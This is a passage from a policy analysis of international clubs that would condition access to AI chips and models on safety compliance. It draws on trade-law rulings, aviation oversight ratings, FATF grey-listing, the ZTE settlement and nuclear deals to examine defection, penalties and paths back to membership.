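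The government would also have to avoid the mistakes in the original shrimp rule. It would need to accept other testing methods that work as well as its own, give every country reasonable time to comply, and explain its refusals. It should also admit a careful company's model even if the company's home country has no AI regulator. Trager and colleagues' proposal to certify whole countries would be open to challenge on this last point unless companies could also qualify individually.

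The United States would have a more basic difficulty, because a mandatory test for foreign models alone would look like protectionism. It was able to defend its shrimp rule partly because American boats had to use the same devices, but American AI companies have only made voluntary promises to accept audits. The EU is in a stronger position because its AI Act applies the same rules to European and foreign providers.

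Export bans also need an exception, and the American chip controls rely on the one for national security. That exception lets a country do what it considers necessary for its essential security interests, but only in certain circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations". In 2019 a WTO panel ruled that it could judge whether such an emergency existed. It found one between Russia and Ukraine, so Russia could restrict Ukrainian goods crossing its territory.

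Later panels have been less willing to accept the security defence. In 2020 a panel accepted that Saudi Arabia faced an emergency in its dispute with Qatar, but ruled that the emergency was unrelated to Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute the piracy of a Qatari broadcaster's programmes. In December 2022, panels rejected the defence for American tariffs on steel and aluminium and for an American rule on labelling goods from Hong Kong, finding no sufficiently serious emergency in either case. China brought a complaint about the US chip controls the same month.

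Under these rulings, the United States might be able to justify refusing chips to a military rival. It would have more trouble justifying a refusal to sell to Brazil on the grounds that Brazilian developers don't test their models, since careless testing by a friendly country is hard to call an emergency in international relations. The exception for protecting life would fit a testing requirement better, though the government would need evidence that its test identifies dangerous models.

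A government that loses at the WTO can often ignore the ruling. The Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, because the United States blocked new appointments. The United States maintains that only a country itself can judge its security needs, and it appealed the 2022 rulings. Because the Appellate Body could not hear the appeals, the rulings never became binding. The EU and China have agreed to use a substitute appeal process with each other, so a dispute between them could still end in a binding decision. For an American rule, fairness matters mainly because other governments are more likely to cooperate with a condition they consider legitimate.

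### Rating other countries' aviation regulators

Ho and colleagues compare restrictions on AI from uncertified countries with aviation, where governments can keep out flights from countries that fall short of international standards. The closest example is a programme that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has run since 1992. Its inspectors assess foreign governments rather than airlines, checking whether each government has adequate aviation laws, enough qualified inspectors, a sound licensing system and the power to make airlines fix problems. The standards are set by the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, rather than by the United States.

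A country that fails falls from Category 1 to Category 2. Its airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States, under closer inspection, but can't add routes. American airlines also have to stop selling seats under their own names on flights run by that country's airlines. The penalty limits growth without stranding passengers, and gives the country's airlines a reason to press their own government for better regulation.

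The FAA downgraded India in January 2014, days after the Indian cabinet had approved 75 more full-time inspectors, and restored its rating in April 2015. Mexico lost its top rating in May 2021 and regained it in September 2023, after changing its aviation law. Thailand took more than nine years to regain its rating, from December 2015 to April 2025. Thai Airways had stopped flying to the United States shortly before the downgrade, so Thailand had fewer flights at stake. Thailand's problems may also have been harder to fix, and three countries are too few to prove that the size of the market made the difference.

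These restored ratings are good evidence that oversight improved, because inspectors had to confirm the changes. It is much harder to establish whether better oversight prevented crashes. Suppose a country has 500,000 airline flights a year and averages one fatal accident per two million flights. Its chance of going five years without a fatal accident is 29%, and would rise to 54% if better oversight halved the risk. Five safe years would therefore be weak evidence that the regulator had improved. Regulators also tend to attract attention after something has gone wrong, so accident records would often improve after a downgrade by luck alone.

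AI catastrophes should be rarer still, which is a good reason to judge AI regulators by their powers and staff, as the FAA judges aviation regulators. But aviation standards draw on decades of crash investigations that showed which practices prevent accidents. An AI regulator could have all the inspectors and legal powers it needed and still not know what to require.

### How AI compares

The table separates three things a safety condition might require, because they differ greatly in cost and in how easy they are to check.

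| Condition | How easy it is to check | Cost of complying | What is at stake for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop using CFCs | Fairly easy, through trade data and air samples | Low, and partly paid by the fund | CFC supplies and some exports |
| Protect turtles | Easy in port, harder at sea | A few hundred dollars a net | A $325.8 million market |
| Regulate airlines competently | Fairly easy, from laws, staff and records | Moderate, mostly for inspectors and training | New routes and partnerships |
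| Test AI models and report incidents | Fairly easy | Low, except perhaps for leading developers | Chips, models or customers |
| Make AI models safe | No accepted test | Unknown | Chips, models or customers |
| Slow AI development | Hard now, perhaps possible after years of work | Very high for the leaders | Chips, models or customers |

The case for conditional access to AI is strongest on market size. The hypothetical order of 100,000 H100 chips would cost about $3.1 billion at about $31,000 each, more than nine times what Americans spend in a year on imported wild-caught shrimp. Most countries have no leading AI developer, so requiring tests and incident reports would cost them little compared with losing an order that size. A fund could help them hire and train inspectors, and experience with the ozone fund suggests that such help might matter as much as the threat of exclusion.

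None of the three precedents required a sacrifice as large as slowing down in an AI race. The ozone treaty came closest because it eliminated a whole product, but the companies that gave up CFCs could sell something else and didn't fall behind their rivals. A leading AI developer that slowed down might lose its lead, and access to foreign chips or customers probably wouldn't make up for that, especially for a developer in the United States, which already controls most of the chips.

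## Why do members defect, and what can a club do about it?

A member of an AI club might cheat in secret, sell to a country the club has excluded, or join a rival club. The leading member, the United States, might also change the terms, which is especially hard to punish because nobody can cut it off from its own chips. Pax Silica, the US-led group on AI supply chains, has already had trouble with a member joining a rival club and with changes to American policy.

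### A club with few rules

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the minerals, energy, chips and other supplies that AI depends on. Seven countries signed its declaration at the launch, and 25 had signed by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that ten of them joined in one week in June.

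Members of Pax Silica get access to shared investment opportunities, and the group encourages joint projects and coordinated export controls, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*. But the group's declaration is non-binding. Under the full text, printed in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, members "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to AI technology, which does not guarantee chips to anyone. The text calls for "trustworthy systems" but includes no model testing requirement, no inspections and no way to suspend a member.

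In June, 35 countries signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement. MLex describes it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, which is nearly the opposite of what a safety club would ask. So Pax Silica shows how governments behave when two great powers compete for partners in AI, but it provides no evidence that countries would keep a safety promise.

### Cheating in secret

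Pax Silica has few rules that a member could break in secret, but a club with safety inspections would have many. The earlier inequality gives the penalty needed to deter a government that is thinking of cheating. It doesn't cover a government that wants to comply but discovers that one of its companies has cheated.

Suppose a regulator finds a forbidden training run at its country's largest AI company, and the club's penalty would cost the country $18 billion. If the government reports the run, the country loses $18 billion. If the government keeps quiet and the club has a 50% chance of finding out, the country's expected loss is $9 billion. The government therefore has a reason to hide the violation, even though it never wanted the violation to happen.

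The club could reduce the penalty to $2 billion for a government that reports the run and stops it, which would make reporting the cheaper choice. Similarly, the first company to confess to a price-fixing cartel can often escape a fine from competition authorities. The discount shouldn't apply if the government ordered the run itself, although outsiders may find that hard to prove.

### Undercutting other suppliers

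A supplier that refuses a dangerous sale loses all the profit, but other countries share the benefit. Suppose either of two countries could fill an order for chips and earn $1 billion, and each would suffer $600 million of expected harm if the buyer got them. If one sells, it comes out $400 million ahead and the other loses $600 million. Together they would be $200 million better off if both refused, but each would like to be the one that sells. Toshiba Machine had the same kind of incentive when it sold tools to a Soviet shipyard.

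AI has fewer suppliers that could undercut one another, but they are spread across several countries. Japan, for example, provides specialty chemicals, as Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser, notes in Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026). Each country would have to give up different customers, and it is harder to ask them to do so when the United States itself allows some sales of H200 chips to China.

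In November 2026, ten Pax Silica partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, agreeing to treat the protection of critical technology supply chains as a shared task. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The declaration provides for five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (Radar Digital, 2026). It may help members coordinate, but each still decides for itself what to sell.

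### Joining the rival club

China has its own group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, and it had 38 founding members by November, according to a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. The agreement takes effect once three countries have ratified it, and China was the first to do so, on 6 November.

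China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) gives the stated aim as developing AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". A year earlier, China's action plan for governing AI called the technology an international public good (Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025)).

Under its agreement, WAICO is to match members that need AI with members that can supply it, help them build their skills, encourage open-source development and coordinate rules and technical standards (Magliveras 2026). The agreement covers only civilian AI. Any state can apply and there are no set criteria, but WAICO's council must approve each application. A member can leave with a year's notice.

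| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Non-binding declaration | Treaty |
| Members | 25 by August 2026 | 38 by November 2026 |
| What members are offered | Joint investment, and an effort to provide AI technology | Training, help finding suppliers, open-source cooperation |
| Safety | Support for "trustworthy systems" | Safe AI as a general aim |

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July. It was the only country known to belong to both, Stanciuc reports, and this alarmed officials in Washington because Kazakhstan has large reserves of minerals used in advanced chips. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership at WAICO's launch.

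In August, Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed the AI Opportunity Statement. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," officials wrote, without naming China. They described signing the Pax Silica declaration as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment". Reuters could not establish when the department would send the letter or whether the wording would change. China responded that making countries choose sides would serve nobody's interests, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026).

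Kazakhstan doesn't seem to have broken any promise, since the Pax Silica declaration doesn't forbid members to join another organisation. The draft letter would add a condition after countries had already signed.

A safety club should care much less about dual membership. If Kazakhstan let inspectors into all of its data centres, its developers would not become more dangerous by also attending meetings in Shanghai. Dual membership becomes dangerous if the rival club supplies chips without requiring inspections. The club could then deter only much smaller gains from cheating, by the earlier inequality. China has few chips to spare at the moment, so WAICO can do more to replace American models and training than American chips. If the club expelled Kazakhstan, it would lose the country's minerals and the ability to inspect its data centres.

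### When the leader changes the terms

Making countries choose between American and Chinese technology also makes them think harder about whether the leader is reliable. Suppose American technology is worth $3 billion a year to a country and Chinese technology $2 billion, and it can have only one. If it trusts both suppliers equally, it will choose the American offer. But if it fully trusts China and sees more than a one-in-three chance that the United States will cut it off, the Chinese offer is worth more.

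Singapore was a founding signatory of Pax Silica and also signed the San Francisco Declaration. On 16 November, as news of that declaration came out, the US Commerce Department announced that exporters would need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore. The same rule covers Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, all WAICO members. The department was worried about diversion, so Singapore had to meet a new security condition even though it had shown its political loyalty.

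The repeated reversals of US chip rules and the June order barring foreigners from two Anthropic models raise the same doubt. Jacob Helberg, the official who set up Pax Silica, defended the order as a way to keep infrastructure safe, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026).

Fedasiuk thinks Pax Silica will last because a country that builds on American chips, cloud services and models would face high switching costs for decades. He also warns of a backlash if the United States treats its partners as vassals. Switching costs discourage members from leaving, but they also make it safer for the leader to treat members badly. A country that understands this may hesitate to become dependent.

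Members that supply something essential can resist by threatening to withhold it. The Netherlands could do this with chipmaking machines and South Korea with memory chips, though withholding them would hurt their own companies. Most members have much less to withhold. Voters may also turn against a club. In the Philippines, tens of thousands of people protested against a planned Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026).

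### What the United States and China promised each other

After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. They also planned a memorandum on preventing military crises, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

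President Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military action on its own (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

None of the reported terms includes a penalty for breach. A communication channel may not need one, because both countries benefit from knowing whether an incident was an accident. The military promise is harder to rely on, because neither country has described how the other could check that a human made a decision, or how it would respond if no human had.

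The two governments have things they could withhold from each other. In September they extended a trade truce by two months and continued work on lowering tariffs on about $30 billion of goods. They could have made those benefits depend on the AI promises, but neither the published accounts nor Bessent's remarks mention a link. Such a link could be risky, since a tariff dispute might then close the channel both sides would need in an emergency.

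### Start with small penalties

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation water for generations. She found that the lasting ones usually gave first offenders a small penalty and increased it for serious or repeated offences. In some Japanese villages, a guard who caught someone breaking the rules of the common land could demand cash and sake. Persistent offenders could face ostracism or banishment.

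Ostrom argued that many people will follow a rule as long as they believe others do too. A small fine shows everybody that monitors are watching, and it doesn't ruin someone who made a mistake. Small penalties could help with governments that race mainly because they fear falling behind.

Suppose inspectors check each member of an AI club once a year for three years. As before, they flag 90% of cheats and 5% of honest members. If each year's errors are independent, the club's patience makes a large difference:

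| Rule for expulsion | Constant cheats expelled within three years | Honest members expelled within three years |
|---|---|---|
| First flag | 99.9% | 14% |
| Second flag | 97% | 0.7% |
| Third flag | 73% | 0.01% |

Waiting for a second flag protects nearly all the honest members and still catches most of the cheats. But a country might need to cheat only once. If the first penalty were a delay costing it $600 million, a country planning one secret training run would expect to lose only $540 million, which is trivial if the run might win the AI race. One violation could also do far more harm than a stolen bucket of water does to an irrigation system, because one dangerous model might cause a catastrophe. The club should therefore reserve small penalties for late reports and failed paperwork, and respond to strong evidence of a forbidden training run with immediate suspension.

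### Pay suppliers for lost sales

In the example with two suppliers, the seller would gain $400 million by defecting. The other country could persuade it not to sell by paying it slightly more than that, and could afford to because it would avoid $600 million of harm. The United States did something similar in the 1970s, when it compensated France for withdrawing an offer to sell South Korea a nuclear reprocessing plant.

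The cost of compensating a manufacturer for refusing an order depends on how scarce chips are. If the manufacturer has sold out, it can offer the chips to the next customer. On an order worth $3.1 billion, a replacement buyer who pays 5% less would reduce its revenue by $155 million. In a glut there might be no replacement buyer, and the club would have to cover the whole lost profit. A club that set up its fund during a shortage could easily make it too small.

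Companies would also have a reason to claim compensation for orders they never expected to fill. The club could base payments on past sales to that country, but then a supplier just entering the market would receive nothing.

### Share the decision to expel

In supplier groups that work by consensus, one ally of the accused member can block a penalty. If the leader decides alone, members may suspect it is punishing a commercial rival. A qualified majority vote that excludes the accused would avoid both problems.

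According to Magliveras, WAICO's council needs two-thirds of all members for a quorum and, if it can't reach consensus, decides by two-thirds of the members present and voting. With 38 members, 26 would make a quorum and 18 could carry a vote, fewer than half the membership. A chip club would want broader support than that to expel a member, especially from the countries that would have to stop selling.

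The difficult part is persuading the United States to accept such a rule, because its export law lets it refuse a licence however the other members vote. It could still promise to exclude a member for a safety breach only if inspectors had found one and other suppliers agreed to the exclusion. It would probably keep the right to act alone in a security emergency, so the promise would mean little unless the club defined an emergency narrowly.

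### Protect members from an arbitrary cut-off

The supplier could agree to pay compensation if it breaks its promise. In an earlier example, a country had to spend $5 billion on safety work for benefits worth $6 billion, but stayed out because it saw a 30% chance of losing them. If the supplier agreed to pay it $3 billion after an unjustified cut-off, the expected benefits of joining would rise from $4.2 billion to $5.1 billion. That is more than the cost, so the country would join. It would trust the promise more if the supplier deposited the money with a neutral institution in advance.

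An AI club could keep a reserve of computing power in a neutral country for members that lose their supply without having broken the rules. The IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, keeps a similar reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries that lose their normal supply of reactor fuel for reasons such as politics. To qualify, a country has to accept full inspections and have no unresolved problems with them.

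Uranium keeps its value much better than chips do, though. If the world's AI computing power grows 2.5 times a year, a reserve that starts at 5% of the total will fall to 0.8% after two years unless the club keeps buying. The reserve might be enough to keep hospitals' AI systems running during a dispute, but not to replace a national supply of chips.

### Make penalties return automatically

In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The negotiators worried that Russia or China would later veto any attempt to restore UN sanctions, so they reversed the usual procedure, in what diplomats call a snapback:

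1. A government in the deal tells the UN Security Council that Iran has seriously broken its commitments.
2. The Council has 30 days to pass a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted.
3. If it doesn't, the old sanctions return.

Any permanent member could veto the resolution in the second step, so Britain or France could restore the sanctions even if Russia and China objected.

The United States broke the deal first, when President Trump withdrew in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within its limits, which it began to exceed the following year. When the United States tried to trigger the snapback in 2020, nearly all the other Council members refused to recognise the attempt because the United States had left the deal.

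Britain, France and Germany began the process of restoring UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025, less than two months before their power to do so was due to expire. By then Iran had enriched uranium to 60%, far above the 2015 nuclear deal's limit of 3.67%. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four of the nine votes it needed. The sanctions returned at the end of the month.

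The snapback procedure therefore worked as designed, but Russia and China rejected the result as invalid. It also did not settle the dispute, and by 2026 the United States was at war with Iran. The penalty was so severe that the Europeans waited six years after Iran first exceeded its limits before triggering it. A smaller automatic penalty might have been easier to use.

Automatic penalties would be easier to enforce in a chip club, because only a few supplier countries need to cooperate. Licences could expire every year unless inspectors confirmed that the buyer was complying. A government that wanted to protect a friend would then have to win a vote to continue supplying it, instead of just blocking a vote to stop. But automatic expiry would punish honest buyers whenever inspections ran late, so the club would need to grant short extensions for delays that weren't the buyer's fault.

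The Iran deal had no comparable penalty for the United States. When the United States left, Iran could respond only by abandoning its own limits. In an AI club, the buyer's safety rules should not lapse when the supplier breaks its word, because that would make everyone less safe. The deposit described above would punish the supplier without releasing the buyer from them.

### Will excluded countries build their own supply?

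China's response to the chip controls supports the critics' argument that exclusion leads outsiders to build their own supply. Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders for the H200 as it tried to build its own chip industry, although he thought the country was probably many years behind. WAICO's plans for open-source AI could give its members an alternative to American models, though ChinaTechNews reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to Chinese models.

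Most countries can't follow China's example. Suppose a chip industry costs $100 billion to build, and exclusion from the club would cost a country $6 billion a year. Over ten years the country would lose $60 billion, so building the industry would not pay even if exclusion were certain. A much larger country that would lose $30 billion a year would lose $300 billion over the same period, so a one-in-three chance of exclusion would be enough to justify the investment.

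Smaller countries could instead share the cost or wait for China to start exporting chips in large numbers. The switching costs Fedasiuk describes would then hurt the United States, because a country that had rebuilt its data centres around Chinese chips wouldn't quickly return to American ones.

Whether a country invests in its own supply also depends on what could get it excluded. If it can keep its chips by licensing training runs and admitting inspectors, it can mostly avoid exclusion for much less than $100 billion. But good conduct gives it little protection if it might lose them over a mineral deal, a vote at the UN or a change of president in Washington. A club that excluded countries only for clear safety breaches would give them less reason to build their own supply, though China would probably keep building because it also wants to be independent of a military rival.

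## How can an excluded country or company get back in?

An excluded country has little reason to reform unless it knows what would restore its access and believes the supplier will keep its word. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, has more practice at readmitting countries than any chip supplier. By October 2024 it had publicly listed 112 countries and territories for weak controls and removed 85 of them after reforms, according to SAMIFIN's *"Black and grey" lists*.

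### On and off the grey list

Experts from other countries rate each country's laws against FATF's 40 recommendations and judge how well its controls work in practice on 11 measures. FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions* gives the thresholds for review. A country qualifies if, for example, it falls short on 20 or more recommendations, or if it is rated low on six or more of the 11 measures. It can also come up for review because it blocks publication of its evaluation or because a member nominates it. The usual process then has five steps:

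1. The country gets a year to fix its main problems before anyone lists it.
2. If it makes too little progress, it agrees an action plan with FATF, and its government commits to the plan at a high level. FATF then puts it on the "grey list".
3. FATF publishes what remains to be done three times a year.
4. Once the country has done all or nearly all of it, inspectors visit to confirm that the reforms are under way and likely to last.
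5. If the visit goes well, FATF's members decide on removal at their next meeting.

A separate blacklist covers countries that don't cooperate, such as North Korea.

Algeria committed to its plan in October 2024. FATF judged in February 2026 that Algeria had substantially finished, according to *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), and removed it from the grey list in June after a successful visit. South Africa had 22 tasks, with deadlines from January 2024 to January 2025, according to Afronomicslaw. It left the list in October 2025, along with Burkina Faso, Mozambique and Nigeria. The latest removals, in October 2026, were Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, according to FIN-FSA's *International cooperation* (2026). Monaco had been on the list since June 2024, according to NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026).

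Countries have often taken more than three years to get off FATF's list. When South Africa was listed in 2023, its treasury said that removal typically took one to three years, according to Business Day. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) gives the dates of 59 listings that began between 2008 and 2017 and had ended by 2021. The median length was 40 months, and 52 ended within five years. The shortest lasted eight months and the longest, Pakistan's, seven years. These figures leave out countries that never got off the list, including Syria, which was listed in 2010 and was still on the list in February 2026.

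Ethiopia, Sri Lanka, and Trinidad and Tobago all left the list and were back on it within about five years. Kida and Paetzold explain that FATF used to check mainly whether a country had the right laws, and began in 2012 and 2013 to put more weight on whether the laws worked. An AI club could make the same mistake if it restored access as soon as a country passed a licensing law.

### Why banks enforce a list that doesn't bind them

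FATF doesn't ask its members to impose extra checks on grey-listed countries, and it warns banks against cutting off whole classes of customers, but some banks do so anyway. Morse (2019) argues in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* that listing gives banks and investors credible information about risk and makes their expectations of the market more stable. A bank that expects others to withdraw has more reason to withdraw itself. Dealing with a listed country also means more paperwork, so a small market may not be worth the effort.

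Estimates of the damage vary widely. Kida and Paetzold, whose study the IMF published, used data on 89 mostly emerging and developing economies and found that listing reduced incoming capital by an average of 7.6% of GDP, measured quarterly. Only 0.7% of their observations involved a listing, so a few unusual countries could have had a large influence. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) estimates a fall of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, and a total cost, including extra money leaving the country, of about 1% of annual GDP. It also cites later work by Case-Ruchala and Nance, who also wrote *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do* (2020), as showing that such results depend heavily on which countries researchers include and how they define listing.

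Lagarda and Verastegui find that only 40% to 70% of the lost flows return after a country gets off the list, probably because banks that have closed their accounts with the country's banks find it expensive to start again. A chip club could have a similar problem. Governments can reissue an export licence in a day, but the manufacturer may already have sold the next year's chips to someone else.

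None of this shows that the listed countries now have less money laundering. Lagarda and Verastegui say their findings cover only financial pressure and compliance. A country that completes its action plan has done what FATF asked. In the same way, a government that licensed training runs would have done what a club asked, even if its developers' models were unsafe.

### ZTE buys its way back

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, admitted in March 2017 that it had illegally sent American technology to Iran, and agreed to pay $892 million. The US Commerce Department suspended a seven-year ban on ZTE buying American goods, on condition that the company kept its promises, which included disciplining the employees involved. ZTE dismissed four senior people but paid full bonuses to most of the other 35, then told the department it had punished them.

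In April 2018, the department activated the ban. American companies supplied an estimated quarter or more of ZTE's components, and within a month ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped. In June it accepted a new settlement:

- It paid a $1 billion fine.
- It put another $400 million in escrow, which it would lose if it broke the agreement.
- It replaced its board and senior managers.
- It agreed to pay for a compliance team, chosen by the department and answerable to it, for ten years.
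- The department kept the power to reimpose a ban during those ten years.

In early July, the department let ZTE buy what it needed to maintain existing networks and phones. It lifted the rest of the ban on 13 July, after the escrow money arrived. ZTE had been cut off for about three months.

Few companies have given up as much as ZTE did to regain access, but it got the chance partly because President Trump intervened. In May he announced that he and President Xi were working to get the company back into business "fast", because China was losing too many jobs. The US Senate voted to restore the ban, but Congress dropped the measure from the final law. Another company could reasonably have concluded that political support would help it as much as a compliance department would.

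The settlement also depended on things an outsider could check, such as who sat on the board and where components went. When Anthropic regained permission to offer its models to foreigners in June 2026, the main fix was to a model's safeguards, which are much harder to judge.

### Sixty days to allow an inspection

A company can also lose access because of something its government does. American officials need China's cooperation to visit Chinese buyers and check how they are using controlled goods, and for a long time Beijing delayed many of these visits. In October 2022, the Commerce Department set deadlines. If a government prevented a visit for 60 days, the department would begin adding the buyer to its Unverified List, which means more paperwork and no licence exemptions. After another 60 days without a visit, it would begin moving the buyer to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Exporters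 need a licence to supply companies on that list and often can't get one.

The department put 31 Chinese organisations on the Unverified List the day it announced the policy. China then allowed more visits, and the department removed 25 Chinese organisations from the list in December and another 27 in August 2023. Russia didn't cooperate, and the department moved nine Russian organisations to the Entity List. The same deadline worked on China, which still wanted American goods, but failed on Russia, which was already under heavy sanctions for invading Ukraine.

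A successful visit removes only one reason for exclusion. The department moved Yangtze Memory, a Chinese memory maker among the 31, to the Entity List in December 2022, citing the risk that it would supply blacklisted companies such as Huawei. The visits also didn't stop most smuggling, since smugglers don't give their real customers' addresses. But China changed its conduct within ten weeks in return for something specific, after years of general complaints about access had failed to bring about that change.

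It is harder to remove a company from the Entity List than to add one. A committee of several US departments can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so a single department can keep a reformed company on the list.

### India gets in without the usual condition

From 1992, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules barred most nuclear sales to India because India refused full inspections. India reached an agreement with the United States in 2005, and the group exempted India in September 2008 after heavy American lobbying.

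As concessions, India agreed to open 14 of its 22 existing or planned power reactors to international inspectors, tighten its export controls and continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the members that wanted stronger terms, such as an automatic end to trade if India tested again, but they gave way.

The deal brought more of India's reactors under inspection, which was an improvement, and India hasn't tested a weapon since 1998. But India kept eight reactors closed to inspectors, and critics pointed out that importing fuel for the other 14 would free its own uranium for bombs. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and didn't get it. The United States wanted India as a partner, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group had no published test that India had passed and Pakistan had failed. An AI club would be doing the equivalent if it sold unlimited chips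 to a country that kept a third of its large data centres closed to inspectors.

### What other governments learned from Libya

In December 2003, Libya agreed to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. The following month, the United States flew out about 25 tonnes of documents and equipment. It lifted most of its trade sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. This worked quite well as a path back to normal trade, with rewards following each stage of disarmament.

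In March 2011, Western countries began bombing Libya during an uprising against its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. Rebels killed him that October. North Korea's foreign ministry called the earlier disarmament deal a trick to disarm Libya before invading it, and Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi for handing over his equipment.

The comparison isn't entirely fair. The UN Security Council authorised the intervention to protect civilians from Gaddafi's forces, and Libya was far from having a bomb. The 2003 deal also contained no promise to keep Gaddafi in power. But Libya had given up something it couldn't quickly rebuild, while the other side could turn hostile within weeks. A country that stops a frontier AI project to regain its chips might fear the same thing. A chip club can't offer to defend that country, but it can at least promise in writing not to add unrelated demands once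 the project has stopped.

### Designing a way back

These cases suggest that a club should publish its criteria, as FATF does, before it excludes anyone, so that a country can see what it has to do and other members can see whether it has done it. If the terms emerge only in negotiations, as they did for ZTE and India, countries have more reason to look for political favours.

Access should return in steps. Otherwise a club has to either restore all of a country's access after a promising start or withhold everything for years. FATF has offered an intermediate step even to Iran, which is on its blacklist. It would consider suspending some measures if Iran ratified and properly applied two UN conventions, although Iran would remain listed until it completed its whole plan. Iran told FATF in January 2026 that it had ratified them, but FATF found its reservations too broad.

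The club also needs a deadline for its decisions. FATF's members meet three times a year, so a country that finishes its work never waits long for its case to be considered. People who don't gain or lose from the result should make the decision. Chip makers want their customer back, and a rival developer's government may prefer to keep a competitor out. Inspectors and judges from countries with neither interest would be more credible than one supplier's officials or a president.

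Finally, some countries will need help. FATF (2024) decided not to actively review the least developed countries in its next round unless they posed a significant risk, and said that those it did review could get two years to improve before being listed. FIA's *How the FATF lists and de-lists countries* (2025) notes that experts from countries that have left the list often help others. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, warns that grey-listing can reduce foreign aid to poor countries, which can make reform harder to pay for. But money and advice are not always enough. RUSI's *The FATF Gains Momentum in Breaking Africa's Cycle of Grey Listing* describes South Sudan as having no real chance of leaving soon, because it lacks the security and courts that FATF's requirements assume.

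### After an undeclared training run

Suppose inspectors discover that a member country's largest AI company has secretly trained a model with 10²⁶ operations, and that the government knew and did not report it. As in earlier examples, losing the club's chips and models would cost the country $6 billion a year. The club immediately suspends the country. A panel from uninvolved countries has three months to confirm or overturn the finding. If the panel confirms it, the country can return over two years.

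| Months since suspension | What the country must do to move on | What it can get during this stage | Share of benefits withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | Hand over the records and the model, and open every large data centre to inspectors | Nothing new | 100% |
| 6–12 | License large training runs and pay for a working regulator | Hosted models and some rented compute | 75% |
| 12–18 | Pass random inspections and staff interviews | A first delivery of 25,000 chips | 50% |
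| 18–24 | Pass more inspections with no new violation | Another 25,000 chips | 25% |
| After 24 | Keep to the ordinary rules | The rest of its 100,000 chips | 0% |

The club restores access to hosted models and rented compute first because it can withdraw them again, unlike purchased chips. Hospitals and other essential services could keep their hosted models throughout the exclusion, at little risk.

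The panel would have 60 days after each inspection to approve the next step. If it missed the deadline, the country would move up provisionally. This reverses the Iran snapback, where sanctions returned by default. The 60 days would pause whenever the country refused to let inspectors in, so it couldn't gain by stalling.

A poor country could ask the club to pay for inspection equipment and train its regulators, but it would still have to pay any fine itself.

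The secret model is the hardest part of the violation to undo. A bank that launders money can close the accounts, and Libya's nuclear equipment was bulky enough to fill aircraft, but a model fits on a few hard drives, so the company can hand over one copy and hide another. Inspectors can search, question engineers and watch for the model's use on large clusters, but they can't prove that no copy exists. If the company got a valuable model out of its violation, it would be better off than an honest rival even after it returned to compliance. The country should therefore pay a fine at least as large as its estimated gain, and the club could spend the fine on inspections.

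### Does an easy return make cheating cheaper?

On these numbers, it does. The country loses all its benefits for six months, then 75%, 50% and 25% of them over the next three half-years. That adds up to 1.25 years of benefits, or $7.5 billion. A fixed three-year exclusion would cost it $18 billion. If the country has a 50% chance of getting caught, the expected penalty is $3.75 billion with a gradual return, compared with $9 billion for the fixed exclusion. Adding a $4 billion fine to the gradual return raises its expected penalty only to $5.75 billion.

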